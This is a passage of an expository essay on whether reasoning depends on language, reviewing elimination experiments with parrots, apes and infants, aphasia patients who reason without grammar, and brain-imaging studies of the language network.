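Griffin had already had about sixty practice trials, in which he did badly because he favoured one colour or had an injured foot. He might have learned from them to choose the cup next to the empty one, so the researchers mixed in trials where this rule was wrong. In eight of these, they hid a single nut in one pair of cups and showed him an empty cup in the other pair. He never chose the cup next to the empty one, and in six of the eight he tried the pair with the nut.

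In another eight trials, the researchers hid a nut in one pair of cups and a Skittle, which he liked better, in the other. They then showed him that the cup next to the nut was empty, so he could take a certain nut or a one-in-two chance of a Skittle. He gambled five times. The researchers had rigged two of the eight trials so that he would win if he gambled, but he gambled on the first trial, before he had won anything. In the ordinary trials mixed in with these, he took the certain cup 15 times out of 16. He seems to have treated a certain reward differently from a possible one, rather than following a rule to choose the cup next to the empty one.

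Results from one gifted bird are limited evidence, so Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the experiment with three more parrots in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*. Pepperberg writes in Lafeber's *Replication In The Lab* that all three did at least as well as five-year-old children. Two of them, Pepper and Franco, are companion animals.

The parrots show that an animal can pass the four-cup task without words for "or" and "not". They are weaker evidence that an animal can pass it without any language, because Griffin had spent about twenty years learning English labels. Apes and monkeys without such training are a better test of the second claim.

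### Baboons and great apes

In a 2021 study, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues gave baboons two choices from two pairs of cups, with food hidden in one cup of each pair. If the first cup a baboon chooses is empty, it should stay with that pair, because the other cup must have the food. If the first cup has food, the other cup in the pair must be empty, so the baboon should switch to the other pair. Of nine baboons, four passed the preliminary tests, and three of these stayed with the pair more often than chance after finding a cup empty. After finding food, the same three chose at random. They apparently understood that at least one cup in each pair had food, but not that only one did. Children don't reliably understand that only one cup has food until they are five.

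In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found the opposite difficulty in chimpanzees. The chimpanzees stayed with the pair 48 per cent of the time when the experimenter revealed an empty cup, and correctly switched pairs 85 per cent of the time when the experimenter revealed food and threw it away. Choosing at random among the three remaining cups would give 33 and 67 per cent, so they improved on chance by similar amounts. Engelmann's team suggested that the chimpanzees were adjusting probabilities and did not treat certainty as a special category.

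Jones and Call tested 19 great apes: eight bonobos, six chimpanzees, three gorillas and two orangutans. When the experimenter revealed an empty cup, the apes stayed with that pair of cups only 40 per cent of the time. But a five-year-old orangutan did very well in the version with two choices, switching pairs in 8 per cent of trials after finding a cup empty and in 89 per cent after finding food.

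She might have been following the simple rule "stay after losing, switch after winning". Jones and Call therefore retested the better apes, along with a new group of chimpanzees, and in some trials put both pieces of food in the same pair, so that the rule gave the wrong answer. The apes adjusted to where the food had gone, which the rule can't explain. However, they no longer did well even on the ordinary trials. Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup task may demand too much memory and self-control to be a good test of apes' reasoning.

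The table compares some of these results with what different ways of thinking would produce.

| | Chooses the certain cup of three | Chooses the certain cup of four |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicted:* avoids empty cups, otherwise chooses at random | 33% | 33% |
| *Predicted:* treats one guess as a fact | 50% | 50% |
| *Predicted:* always works out which cup is certain | 100% | 100% |
| Children aged two and a half | 47% | 36% |
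| Children aged three | 60% | 58% |
| Children aged five | 72% | 76% |
| Engelmann's chimpanzees | 51% | 48% |
| Griffin | 88% | 90% |

Leahy and Carey's theory closely fits the results from Engelmann's chimpanzees, but a score near 50 per cent could have another cause. An animal that chooses each cup in proportion to the cup's chance of containing food will also pick the certain cup half the time, since the three chances are 1, ½ and ½.

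Changing the odds helps to separate these explanations. In a study by Daniel Hanus and Call, chimpanzees chose a cup that was sure to contain food 44 per cent of the time when the other piece of food was in one of two cups, but 78 per cent when it was in one of four. Three-year-olds did much the same in a separate study, at 52 and 79 per cent. If the chimpanzees and children had picked one possible location and treated it as a fact, the number of cups should have made no difference. Leahy and Carey can reply that an animal or child may learn that a cup chosen from a large group is usually empty, without thinking about possibilities.

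### Half a grape

Someone who treats a guess as a fact should be as confident in it as in something she has seen. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, used this prediction to test Leahy and Carey's theory on nine zoo chimpanzees. The experimenter put a grape under one of two cups, either in full view or behind a screen, and let the chimpanzee choose a cup. Before revealing what was under the chosen cup, she replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee either keep its cup or take the half grape.

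A chimpanzee that saw the grape being hidden should keep its cup rather than take the half grape. One that guessed has a one-in-two chance of a whole grape, worth half a grape on average, so it might reasonably do either. On average, the chimpanzees took the half grape in 11 per cent of trials when they had seen the hiding and 53 per cent when they had not, so they don't seem to have treated their guesses as facts.

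Perhaps the screen itself made the chimpanzees cautious. In a second experiment, the screen was always there but sometimes hid only one cup, so there was nothing to guess. The chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11 per cent of trials when the screen hid one cup and 37 per cent when it hid two.

The last experiment tested elimination. After the chimpanzee had chosen a cup, the experimenter showed it what was under the other cup and took that cup away. The chimpanzees took the half grape only 13 per cent of the time when the other cup was empty and the grape had to be under the chosen one, compared with 71 per cent when the other cup had the grape and the chosen one had to be empty. In an earlier version, which placed the half grape where the other cup had been, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant across all trials.

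This result is hard to explain as avoidance, because the chimpanzees were judging a cup that nobody had opened. It also rules out the "maybe A, maybe B" account, since learning about one cup changed how much they would risk on the other. But Jones and Call acknowledge that the chimpanzees might have adjusted a probability instead of deducing where the grape was.

### Surprised infants

Researchers can study infants' reasoning by measuring how long they look at something. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed infants films in which two objects, such as an umbrella and a doll, had identical tops. A screen hid both objects, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible and the infant could not tell which it was. Then the screen dropped and revealed the umbrella, so the object in the cup had to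 be the doll. Finally, the umbrella left the scene, and the cup revealed either the doll or, impossibly, another umbrella.

The researchers tested 24 infants of each age in each experiment. On average, 19-month-olds looked at the impossible ending for 10.5 seconds and the possible one for 7.7 seconds. For 12-month-olds, the times were 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. Both age groups also looked longer at the impossible ending in another pair of experiments, where the *possible* ending showed the same object twice in a row. This suggests that the infants weren't only reacting to the repetition.

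When the infants could first work out what was in the cup, their pupils widened more than in films where they had seen the object go in, which suggests that they were thinking harder. They also looked from the visible object to the cup in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent when no inference was needed. Adults watching similar films reacted in the same way, but faster.

One-year-olds appear to reason by elimination, yet children more than twice their age fail with four cups. This is probably because the films are closer to the two-cup task. They involve only two possibilities, and the infant never has to compare something certain with something merely possible. An infant could guess that the umbrella is in the cup, see it elsewhere, and change her guess to the doll. Another could guess the doll from the start. Both would expect the doll at the end, so the looking times don't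 count against Leahy and Carey.

*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* (2020) responds that infants who guess would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because half would guess correctly at first and half of the others would guess correctly on their second try. This assumes that an infant might repeat a guess that has just proved wrong. If she drops that guess, only the right answer is left.

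Critics have also suggested that the infants were simply keeping track of two objects. An infant who remembers one umbrella and one doll, and then finds the umbrella, has only the doll left to match to the cup. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues allow that the infants' logic may depend on this kind of tracking. They still think elimination is the simpler explanation, because a thinker who tests alternatives one after another must already represent them.

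### Between two and four

The evidence from slightly older children is mixed. In a 2021 study, children aged two and a half to three did as well on a modified four-cup task as five-year-olds had done in earlier studies, which suggested that the original task had been too demanding. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2026) obtained the same result in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* But when they made the same changes to the three-cup task, which should be easier, children did less well than the four-cup result would predict. When children were given more trials on the four-cup task, their performance fell back to the usual level. Leahy and colleagues conclude that the changes did not reveal a hidden ability to distinguish what is from what might be.

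Other tasks give more favourable results. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 children aged about two or three used elimination to learn a new word, to learn a fact about a person and to work out who had won a race. For example, a child who hears an unfamiliar word while looking at a ball and an unfamiliar gadget can reject the ball because she already knows its name. In another study, 73 three-year-olds had to work out which of two gumball machines must, or might, give the gumball an experimenter wanted. One abstract, *Three-year-olds Ability to Reason using Disjunctive Syllogism*, describes the results as suggesting an emerging ability, while the preprint's title makes a stronger claim, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*.

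Using language in the task may help children reason by elimination. Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea (2024), in *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, note that children under three fail wordless tasks, but that even two-and-a-half-year-olds choose correctly more often than chance when the experimenter tells them which cup the toy is *not* in. The sentence may make the right premise stand out. If so, language would help children reason, but this wouldn't show that they need it to do so.

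### Maps, opposites and logic

An animal that becomes almost certain where the food is may still lack the concepts "or" and "not". In *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009), Michael Rescorla argues that Chrysippus' dog could be using a mental map with probabilities on it, an idea he takes from robotics.

Suppose the dog starts by giving each path a one-in-three chance, and that its nose misses a scent one time in ten. If it smells nothing on the first path, the chance that the hare went that way falls to about 5 per cent, and the chance for each of the others rises to nearly 48 per cent. If it smells nothing on the second path either, the chance for the third rises to about 83 per cent. The dog may then think it isn't worth stopping to sniff. It needs no symbol for "or" or "not", because the chances have to add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one raises the others.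 Similarly, the layout of the spoon, plate and knife diagram made an extra premise unnecessary.

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues think representing a set of alternatives amounts to representing "or". The disagreement is partly about what it takes to have a concept. A person with the concept "or" can apply it to anything, such as suspects, days of the week or meanings of a word, whereas a map of places only helps to eliminate places. The study of words, people and races is therefore better evidence for a general concept than any number of cup tasks, but the children in it already knew some language.

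Bermúdez allows that animals can use pairs of opposites, such as "present" and "absent", as a simpler substitute for "not". "The food is absent from A" describes the food, much as "the food is red" does, and doesn't require thinking that a thought is false. If the animal also expects food absent from A to be present in B, it can conclude that the food is in B. This substitute is limited because many things have no ready opposite. For example, no single property is shared by everything that is not an umbrella.

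Pepperberg and colleagues propose an experiment that would help to test this. An animal would learn that X predicts a treat on the left and that anything other than X predicts a treat on the right. They report that human infants in such experiments have learned the rule for X but not the rule for everything else. This would be expected if infants have concepts of opposites but not a general concept of "not", although they might also find the second rule harder for other reasons.

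The cup experiments rule out some explanations. Avoidance can't account for the half-grape results or for the apes' choices between a possible cup and an untouched one. The chimpanzees' willingness to give up a guess and Griffin's success both count against the theory that subjects treat guesses as facts, though it may still be right about young children. But a capable animal would choose the certain cup whether it used Rescorla's probabilities, Bermúdez's opposites or genuine logical concepts.

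### Planning, samples and evidence

If an animal understands that two things might happen, it should prepare for both. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could come out on either side. Children under three and great apes almost always covered just one exit with a hand. Many four-year-olds covered both on the first try. Apes and young children may imagine only one outcome, although they might also have trouble coordinating both hands.

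In a later study, Engelmann and colleagues used a stone that could knock away either of two rewards, and found that chimpanzees prepared for both outcomes. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024) objects that the chimpanzees may simply have wanted the left reward *and* the right one. The two tube exits may also have drawn their attention to both rewards. Redshaw and Suddendorf's task had only one ball to catch, so covering both exits there is better evidence of thinking "left or right".

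Animals also reason from a population to a sample. In one kind of experiment, an ape sees two containers with different mixtures of good and bad food. The experimenter takes an item from each, keeping it hidden in a closed hand, and the ape chooses a hand. Apes tend to choose the hand that drew from the better mixture. Griffin could name the object that someone was most likely to draw from a mixture about as well as children of six or seven. These results show that animals can use proportions without number words, which makes it more plausible that they also use probabilities to solve the cup tasks.

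*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026) extends the research on apes to inferences about the state of a hidden object. Avoiding empty places would not be enough for such an inference, because the apes have to work out something about the food itself.

The chimpanzees in the 2025 study by Schleihauf and colleagues revised their choices when they received stronger evidence, and they also responded when the researchers undermined a clue. For example, a rattle is good evidence that a box contains food until the animal learns that there is a stone inside. An animal that had only learned to go to rattling boxes should still go there. To change its mind, it has to connect the rattle to its cause, and so treat the rattle as a reason that can turn out to be bad. This is evidence of reasoning in a fuller sense than picking the right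 cup is, whether or not the animal uses the concepts "or" and "not".

### Which claims about necessity survive

If reasoning by elimination means becoming more confident of one possibility because another has turned out to be false, it does not require language. The chimpanzees in the half-grape experiment did this without ever having had a language, so language is not necessary for developing or using this ability. Davidson could deny that the chimpanzees have beliefs, but he would then have to explain how a creature without beliefs can judge so well when to give up a gamble. Griffin's success refutes the further claim that nobody can distinguish a certain prize from a possible one without words such as "or" and "maybe".

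Human children might need these words to develop the distinction, even if parrots acquire it in some other way. Children begin to pass the four-cup task at about the time they begin to say "or", but this is weak evidence because memory and attention improve at the same age. A better test would be whether children who grow up without a language ever learn to choose the certain cup.

The experiments also leave open whether language is necessary for deduction. Jones and Call (2025) write that "deductive reasoning is an entirely language-based concept", and suggest that animals' conclusions are probably only probabilistic. If deduction involves language by definition, no animal's behavior could refute the claim, but we would also learn nothing from it about what animals can do. Its defenders can make it testable by saying how an animal that deduces without language would behave differently from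 one that is only good at judging probabilities. Bermúdez's view is easier to test, because an animal that could apply "not" to anything, including things without an opposite, would be a counterexample.

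## Reasoning after language is lost: aphasia and brain imaging

Chimpanzees can reason by elimination without language, but an adult who grew up talking might have come to depend on words to do it. Researchers test this claim of online necessity by giving reasoning tasks to adults who have lost their language, and by scanning healthy adults to see whether the language network is active while they reason.

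Kean and colleagues did both. Their two patients were G.S., who had a stroke at 48 and solved the number puzzles at 50, and S.A., a 78-year-old man who had had aphasia since an infection inside his skull damaged his brain at 45. Both men have large injuries to the left frontal and temporal lobes, and both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar, whether they heard the sentences or read them. In a typical test, the patient sees a picture of a diver splashing a dolphin and another of a dolphin splashing a diver, and chooses the one that matches a sentence. Someone who recognises the words but can't use their order will be right about half the time.

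### Number rules and missing patterns

Suppose the list 3, 5, 3 turns into 3, 5. The rule could be "drop the last number", "keep the first two numbers" or "delete repeats". The next list is 6, 6, 2. The first two rules both give 6, 6, while deleting repeats gives 6, 2. If the correct answer is 6, 2, only "delete repeats" is left. Solving the puzzle therefore takes some reasoning by elimination as well as a good guess. Kean's forty rules included deleting repeats, adding 2 to every number and moving the first three numbers to the end.

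G.S. found 39 of the 40 rules, and S.A. found 19 of the 25 he tried. Neither score was unusual compared with those of forty healthy people of similar age, who tried ten rules each. The men could also show that they knew what they had found, conveying some of the rules with gestures or a sketch, according to Michalowski's MIT news article *Separating logic and language*.

In a second test, the men saw a pattern of shapes with a piece missing and chose the missing piece from five options. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. These scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for their ages. About one person in a hundred of the same age would do as well as S.A., and about four in a hundred as well as G.S. The men's reasoning was clearly still strong, though it may have been even better before their injuries.

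The patients did not try verbal syllogisms, where one judges whether a conclusion follows from two other sentences, because they might have failed just by misunderstanding the sentences. Finding the missing patterns requires some deduction, since one has to reject options that break the rule, but it also requires guessing the rule. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a purely deductive test without words. Until someone devises one, the patients provide better evidence about finding rules than about deduction.

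### What the scans compared

A person solving a puzzle in a scanner also looks at a screen, remembers what was on it and presses buttons. To isolate the reasoning, Kean and colleagues compared each task with a control task that was similar in other ways. Twenty-nine healthy adults took part, though not all did every task. The last column of the table gives the difference in the language network's response between each task and its control.

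| Main condition | Control condition | What the control leaves out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences | Reading lists of made-up words | Word meanings and grammar | 1.55 |
| Working out a number rule | Applying a rule after being told it | Discovering the rule | 0.26 |
| Harder syllogisms | Easier syllogisms | The extra difficulty of the deduction | −0.04 |
| Harder shape patterns | Easier shape patterns | Finding relations between shapes | 0.15 |

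The researchers used the sentence task to locate each person's language network. They then measured the network's response to sentences in separate data, to avoid counting the same activity twice.

Working out a number rule did produce a small but statistically reliable response in the language network, about a sixth as large as the response to sentences. Perhaps some people silently say "reverse" or "add two" when they think of a rule. But the network was no more active during this task than when people read made-up words, and G.S. found the rules even though most of the network was destroyed.

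Any syllogism contains sentences, which the language network must process before anyone can reason about them, so the control for a syllogism has to be another syllogism. An easy problem might have the premises "If the block is large, it isn't yellow" and "The block is large", from which it follows that the block isn't yellow. A hard problem might keep the first premise but change the second to "The block is yellow", from which it follows that the block isn't large. People were slower and less accurate on the hard problems, but the language network responded about equally to both kinds. The same was true when made-up words replaced the real ones, as in "If the tep is ag".

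A weakness of this comparison is that easy syllogisms also require deduction. If the language network contributed equally to both kinds, subtracting one response from the other would hide its contribution. However, the network's total response to the syllogisms was about as strong as its response to sentences of similar length that had nothing to do with logic. If the network supported deduction as well as reading, its response to the syllogisms would probably have been stronger.

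The language network might also have been quiet because the puzzles were too easy to produce a response anywhere. To check this, Kean and colleagues looked at the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. It was more active when people were finding number rules and solving hard patterns. It did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, but some other frontal and parietal areas did. The harder reasoning therefore produced a measurable response, but outside the language network.

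Scans of this kind measure blood flow, which changes over seconds, so they could miss a brief use of words. Kean and colleagues accept that electrodes inside the skull might one day detect such use. They also say their results do not show whether children need language to learn to reason.

### Earlier patients: arithmetic and other minds

In the early twentieth century, the neurologist Henry Head thought aphasia impaired the purposeful use of symbols in general. According to the review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (2021), he held that people with aphasia could do tasks that require only simple perception but not tasks that require an intermediate symbol, whether or not the symbol is a word. On this view, a person who loses grammar should also have trouble with written sums.

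Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, including S.A., then 57, and S.O., a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics. The researchers chose sums that resemble sentences in structure. Swapping the nouns in "The man killed the lion" changes its meaning, just as swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer. Brackets resemble a clause inside another clause. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6 if one does the multiplication first, as the brackets require, but working from left to right gives 24.

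| | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences like "The man killed the lion" (of 100; chance is 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in either order (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums in which the brackets matter (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made many mistakes on the sums with brackets, but rarely by working from left to right. S.A. did so four times, P.R. twice and S.O. once. They could also make up expressions. When S.O. had to keep writing larger numbers that were still less than 3, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on, and changed his method along the way.

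S.A. probably did not do his sums by silently saying number words. When he heard a number between 20 and 100, he picked the right numeral only 46 per cent of the time, but he got 19 of 20 additions right on paper. Varley and colleagues concluded that numerals and an understanding of what they stand for are enough for calculation. Head could not easily explain this result, since numerals are symbols, but it is consistent with the weaker view that calculation requires symbols of *some* kind.

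Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a patient with severe loss of grammar could still reason about causes and about what other people believe. Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs with the help of sentences like "She thinks that the toy is in the box", in which one clause sits inside another. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (2006), Apperly and colleagues tested whether an adult still needs such sentences to reason about beliefs. Their patient, P.H., had severe trouble with this construction, yet performed almost perfectly when he had to work out what someone with a false belief would think. His second-order reasoning, about what one person believes about another's beliefs, was also intact.

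This evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because severe aphasia with otherwise good health is rare and much of the research relies on a few patients. S.A. took part in the arithmetic study and, about twenty years later, in Kean's study, and both he and P.R. took part in research on pictures of events. A single person can refute a universal claim, but several studies of the same person are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

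### Mathematics, code and meaning in the scanner

Brain imaging can include many more people than studies of aphasia. In their 2024 review, Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is largely inactive when people do mathematics, think about what others believe or read computer code. Code is a particularly good test because it has a vocabulary and a grammar, and it often borrows English words such as "if" and "print". Yet it mainly engages the multiple demand network, which suggests that the language network does not respond to everything with words and structure.

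Older studies of logic were less conclusive. Kean and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Martin Monti and colleagues compared two tasks. In one, people judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise, and in the other, whether two sentences gave the same people the same roles. Some brain areas responded more to the logic task and others more to the language task. But comparing sentences is hard, so the language task probably engaged areas for general effort as well as areas for language. Another study reported that logic did not involve the language areas, but it included no language task, so there was no way to locate those areas in the people scanned.

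Judgements about meaning are less clear-cut than mathematics. Fedorenko's team include them among the tasks to which the language network responds little, but *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) found that healthy people's networks responded when they judged pictures of events, with no words present. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, likewise say that pictures and silent films produce some response, though a much weaker one than words do. Looking at a picture may prompt people to describe it silently, or the network may represent some meanings that pictures and sentences share. Either way, S.A. and P.R. show that people can understand the events without the network. Both could still make sense of the event pictures, even though neither could name a single item aloud in a separate test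 of 60 pictures.

The language network's response also seems to depend little on whether a sentence makes sense. Casto and colleagues report that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. They propose that it extracts a rough meaning from a sentence and passes it to other areas, which build a fuller interpretation. For example, when someone reads that a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another, the language network may identify who moves what, while other areas infer whether he uses a knife or presses the pieces together. The proposal is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why people can lose so much language and still know how things like glue behave.

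### Patients who lose both

Most people with aphasia do not reason as well as S.A. and G.S. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports on 81 people who had had a stroke in the left side of the brain. The patients had to match cards showing coloured shapes, without being told whether to go by colour, shape or number. The examiner said only "correct" or "incorrect" and changed the rule without warning after a run of right answers. Patients with aphasia got through an average of 2.6 of the six rules, compared with 4.4 for patients without aphasia.

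Patients who understood less speech found fewer rules (a correlation of 0.46), but their scores were not reliably related to how fluently they spoke or how well they named things. The seven patients with the most severe comprehension problems found at most one rule each. Most of them had Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak easily but make little sense and understand little of what others say.

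In another experiment, 60 patients put pictures in order to tell a story. Those with aphasia scored 35 per cent and the others 61 per cent. Baldo's team contrast this with a test that they think requires less reasoning, in which patients spotted what was missing from a drawing. The scores on that test were 49 and 69 per cent, and the difference was not statistically reliable after the researchers allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury. This contrast is not very convincing, and the card results are stronger evidence. The gap between the groups is 26 points on the story test and 20 on the missing-part test, and more of the patients with aphasia were in the impaired range on the missing-part test (19 per cent) than on the story test (14 per cent).

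Other tests provide similar evidence. In *Is relational reasoning dependent on language?*, Baldo, Bunge and colleagues tested 107 stroke patients with a missing-pattern test much like the one on which S.A. and G.S. excelled. Patients with aphasia had particular trouble with items that required them to relate several shapes, and less trouble with items that only required them to continue a visual pattern. Research on number is also mixed. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) notes that, in earlier series of patients, the worst number problems consistently occurred in people with global aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language.

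People with aphasia can also have trouble isolating one feature of an object. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of recognizing that cherries and bricks are both red. Cherries and bricks differ in almost every other way, and a word like "red" may help people ignore the differences. If so, people who have lost words should have more trouble sorting "yellow things" than "animals", which have many features in common.

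The study *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (2023) tested this prediction. Some people with severe difficulty finding words had particular trouble sorting by single features, but others did not, and this problem was not typical of aphasia in general. In healthy adults, neither kind of sorting produced much activity in the language network. Both engaged the multiple demand network, so the patients who failed may have had damage to areas that help people concentrate on one thing and ignore others.

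### Neighbouring areas and remaining words

Kean and colleagues reply to Baldo that language areas lie next to areas used for reasoning, so a single stroke can damage both. We should therefore expect many patients to lose both abilities even if neither depends on the other. A single patient who had lost language but could still reason would show that reasoning doesn't require language.

Baldo's team partly guarded against this by allowing for the size of each injury, which was important because the injuries of the patients with aphasia were on average more than three times as large. But injuries of equal size can be in different places, and one that spreads towards the reasoning areas will harm reasoning more. Scores on the card test also depend on more than reasoning, because patients must stop using a rule that has just been working. P.H., who understood false beliefs well, did badly on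 it. Baldo and colleagues caution that language and reasoning may use distinct networks that overlap in the brain.

Baldo's team have a better objection to the case studies, which is that the patients had not lost enough language. S.A. had no usable grammar in 2005, but he could still match a spoken word to the right picture 60 times out of 66, and he could often tell whether two words meant the same thing. Baldo's team agree that people can reason without grammar, and some of their own patients without grammar did well. They think reasoning depends on "core language", the ability to understand and produce meaningful language, and that patients like S.A. may keep enough of it to talk to themselves silently. They cite a study of people with aphasia, most of whom had trouble mainly with producing words. In that study, 82 per cent said they could hear the word they wanted in their heads but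 couldn't say it.

This objection limits what we can conclude from the patients. Their success is strong evidence against the view that we reason in sentences, because without grammar, a sentence cannot distinguish "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". It is weaker evidence against the view that single words help, perhaps as labels that keep an idea in mind. Refuting that view would require a patient who reasons well but no longer understands even single words. Baldo's team searched their records for such a person. They found none on the card test, but on the story test one patient with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 per cent, above the average for patients without aphasia.

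Baldo's team say that language supports complex reasoning but is not indispensable to it. This is weaker than saying that people need language while they reason, and the success of S.A. and G.S. does not refute the team's claim.

### What a dissociation can prove

A dissociation between language and reasoning shows that one can fail while the other works. It is better evidence than a correlation, as the example of the flooded house shows, but it can mislead in several ways.

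A patient might pass an easy reasoning test and fail a hard grammar test even if both draw on the same damaged system, because the reasoning test demands less of it. It therefore matters that S.A. and G.S. did so well on the patterns, and not just better than chance. To guard against this problem, researchers usually also look for the opposite case, people who speak fluently but reason badly.

Patients may also have changed their methods since their injuries, like the shepherd who turns to pebbles after losing her number words. G.S. took the tests two years after his injury, and S.A. more than thirty years after. The healthy people who were scanned had no such reason to change their methods.

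Varley and colleagues raise the possibility that a single mechanism handles structure in both sentences and arithmetic, and that aphasia cuts language off from this mechanism without destroying it. Arithmetic could then still use the mechanism directly. S.A.'s arithmetic cannot rule this out. But if the shared mechanism were in the language network, arithmetic should activate that network in healthy people, and it doesn't. The mechanism would have to be somewhere else, and then it is not clear why we should call it a mechanism of language. Even if it exists, people don't need to put mathematics into English to do it.

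Scans can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not that it is necessary for the task. For example, healthy people's language networks responded to pictures of events, but patients without a working language network could still understand the pictures. For number rules, patient studies show that adults do not need the language network, and scans show that they barely use it. For syllogisms, only evidence from scans is available.

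Neither aphasia studies nor brain imaging identifies the format people reason in. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that the aphasia research supports Fodor's hypothesis of a mental language, since the patients must be thinking in something. But they could be reasoning by imagining situations, as Johnson-Laird thinks people do, or using a mixture of formats.

### Separate areas can still influence each other

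Lupyan and colleagues accept that the language network and the areas for reasoning are separate, but deny that this makes reasoning independent of language. They compare reasoning to vision. Nobody thinks seeing is a linguistic process, and damage to the language areas does not make people blind, yet in one experiment, hearing the right word enabled people to see objects that were otherwise invisible to them. If language can influence seeing from a separate part of the brain, it might influence reasoning too.

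Kean and colleagues agree that the language network constantly exchanges information with the systems for knowledge and reasoning, as it must for people to talk about what they know and think. The researchers deny only that people use words and grammar to represent ideas while reasoning about them. The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and most of it concerns effects that these experiments could not detect. For example, a word that someone learned at five might have changed how she sorts shapes at fifty, even if her language network was inactive during the test.

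Anyone who thinks words help people while they are solving a puzzle has to explain why the language network shows so little activity. The help may be too brief for the scanner to detect, or it may come from the sounds of words without their meaning or grammar. Experiments in which people must keep repeating words while they reason test such effects more directly, but they have problems too. One is that repeating syllables mostly engages areas for articulation and hearing speech rather than the language network.

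### Is there a language network at all?

All the imaging evidence depends on researchers having correctly identified the brain's language network. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, defend this identification. They argue that the network's areas are strongly connected to one another and selective for language, and that damage to them causes language problems. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject it. They think it implausible that this network would understand text if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat, because language in daily life involves gestures, faces and situations, and draws on areas all over the brain.

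They also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning, because researchers define the language network as the areas that respond more to sentences than to nonsense, and then report that it responds to language. The complaint would be fair if that were the only finding, but the definition doesn't prevent the same areas from also responding to algebra or number rules. An area that handled both sentences and logic would meet the definition and also respond to logic puzzles. Kean and colleagues looked for this response and did not find it.

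The definition leaves out any area that contributes to language but responds just as strongly to nonsense words as to sentences. Such an area could also be involved in reasoning, and researchers would not count it as overlap. Drijvers and colleagues also object that averaging over thousands of tiny patches of brain can make a region look more specialised than it is. Kean and her colleagues found similar results when they examined each of the five language regions separately, but each region still contains many patches, a few of which might respond to logic.

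Casto and colleagues propose an explanation for why so much of the brain responds to language. They hypothesize that every sentence goes through the language network first, and that other areas join in when the content requires them. A story about what a jealous brother is thinking will engage areas for understanding minds, and directions to the station will engage areas for navigation. Casto's team does not count these areas as part of the language system because they also respond to silent films or to a real street, just as responding to things people see would not make them part of the visual system.

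If "language" means everything the brain does when it understands a story, reasoning would overlap with language, because following a detective story takes reasoning. But this overlap doesn't support the view that people think in words. G.S. can still find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, even though he can't follow the sentences of a detective story.

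## Whether some concepts have to be learned through language

S.A. could subtract on paper after he lost his grammar, and P.H. could still work out what someone with a false belief would think. But both had used language for decades before their brain injuries, so their cases leave open whether they needed it to acquire these abilities.

Lupyan and colleagues suspect that language plays this developmental role in reasoning about other minds. Aphasia mostly spares such reasoning, but deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with it. Both findings fit the idea that people need language to acquire the ability but not to use it. To test such claims, researchers compare people who have a language, or particular words, with people who don't. They can't deprive children of language on purpose, so the groups usually differ in other ways too.

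### Exact numbers

People can see at a glance that there are three cups on a table, but not that there are nine. The psychologist Susan Carey explains this with two systems that people share with other animals. One keeps track of up to three separate objects. The other estimates larger amounts, and its errors grow in proportion to the amount, so if someone's estimates of 10 cups typically vary by 1.5, their estimates of 20 will vary by about 3. Neither system can reliably tell nine cups from ten.

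Carey thinks that children get from there to exact numbers through the counting list. A child first recites "one, two, three, four, five" like a rhyme, and learns the meanings of the first few words one at a time. Then she notices that each further word goes with one more object, and applies this to the rest of the list. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, contrasts this with Gallistel and Gelman's view that the number system is a product of evolution. Spelke thinks grammar plays the main role, especially the rules for combining nouns with words like "some" and "two".

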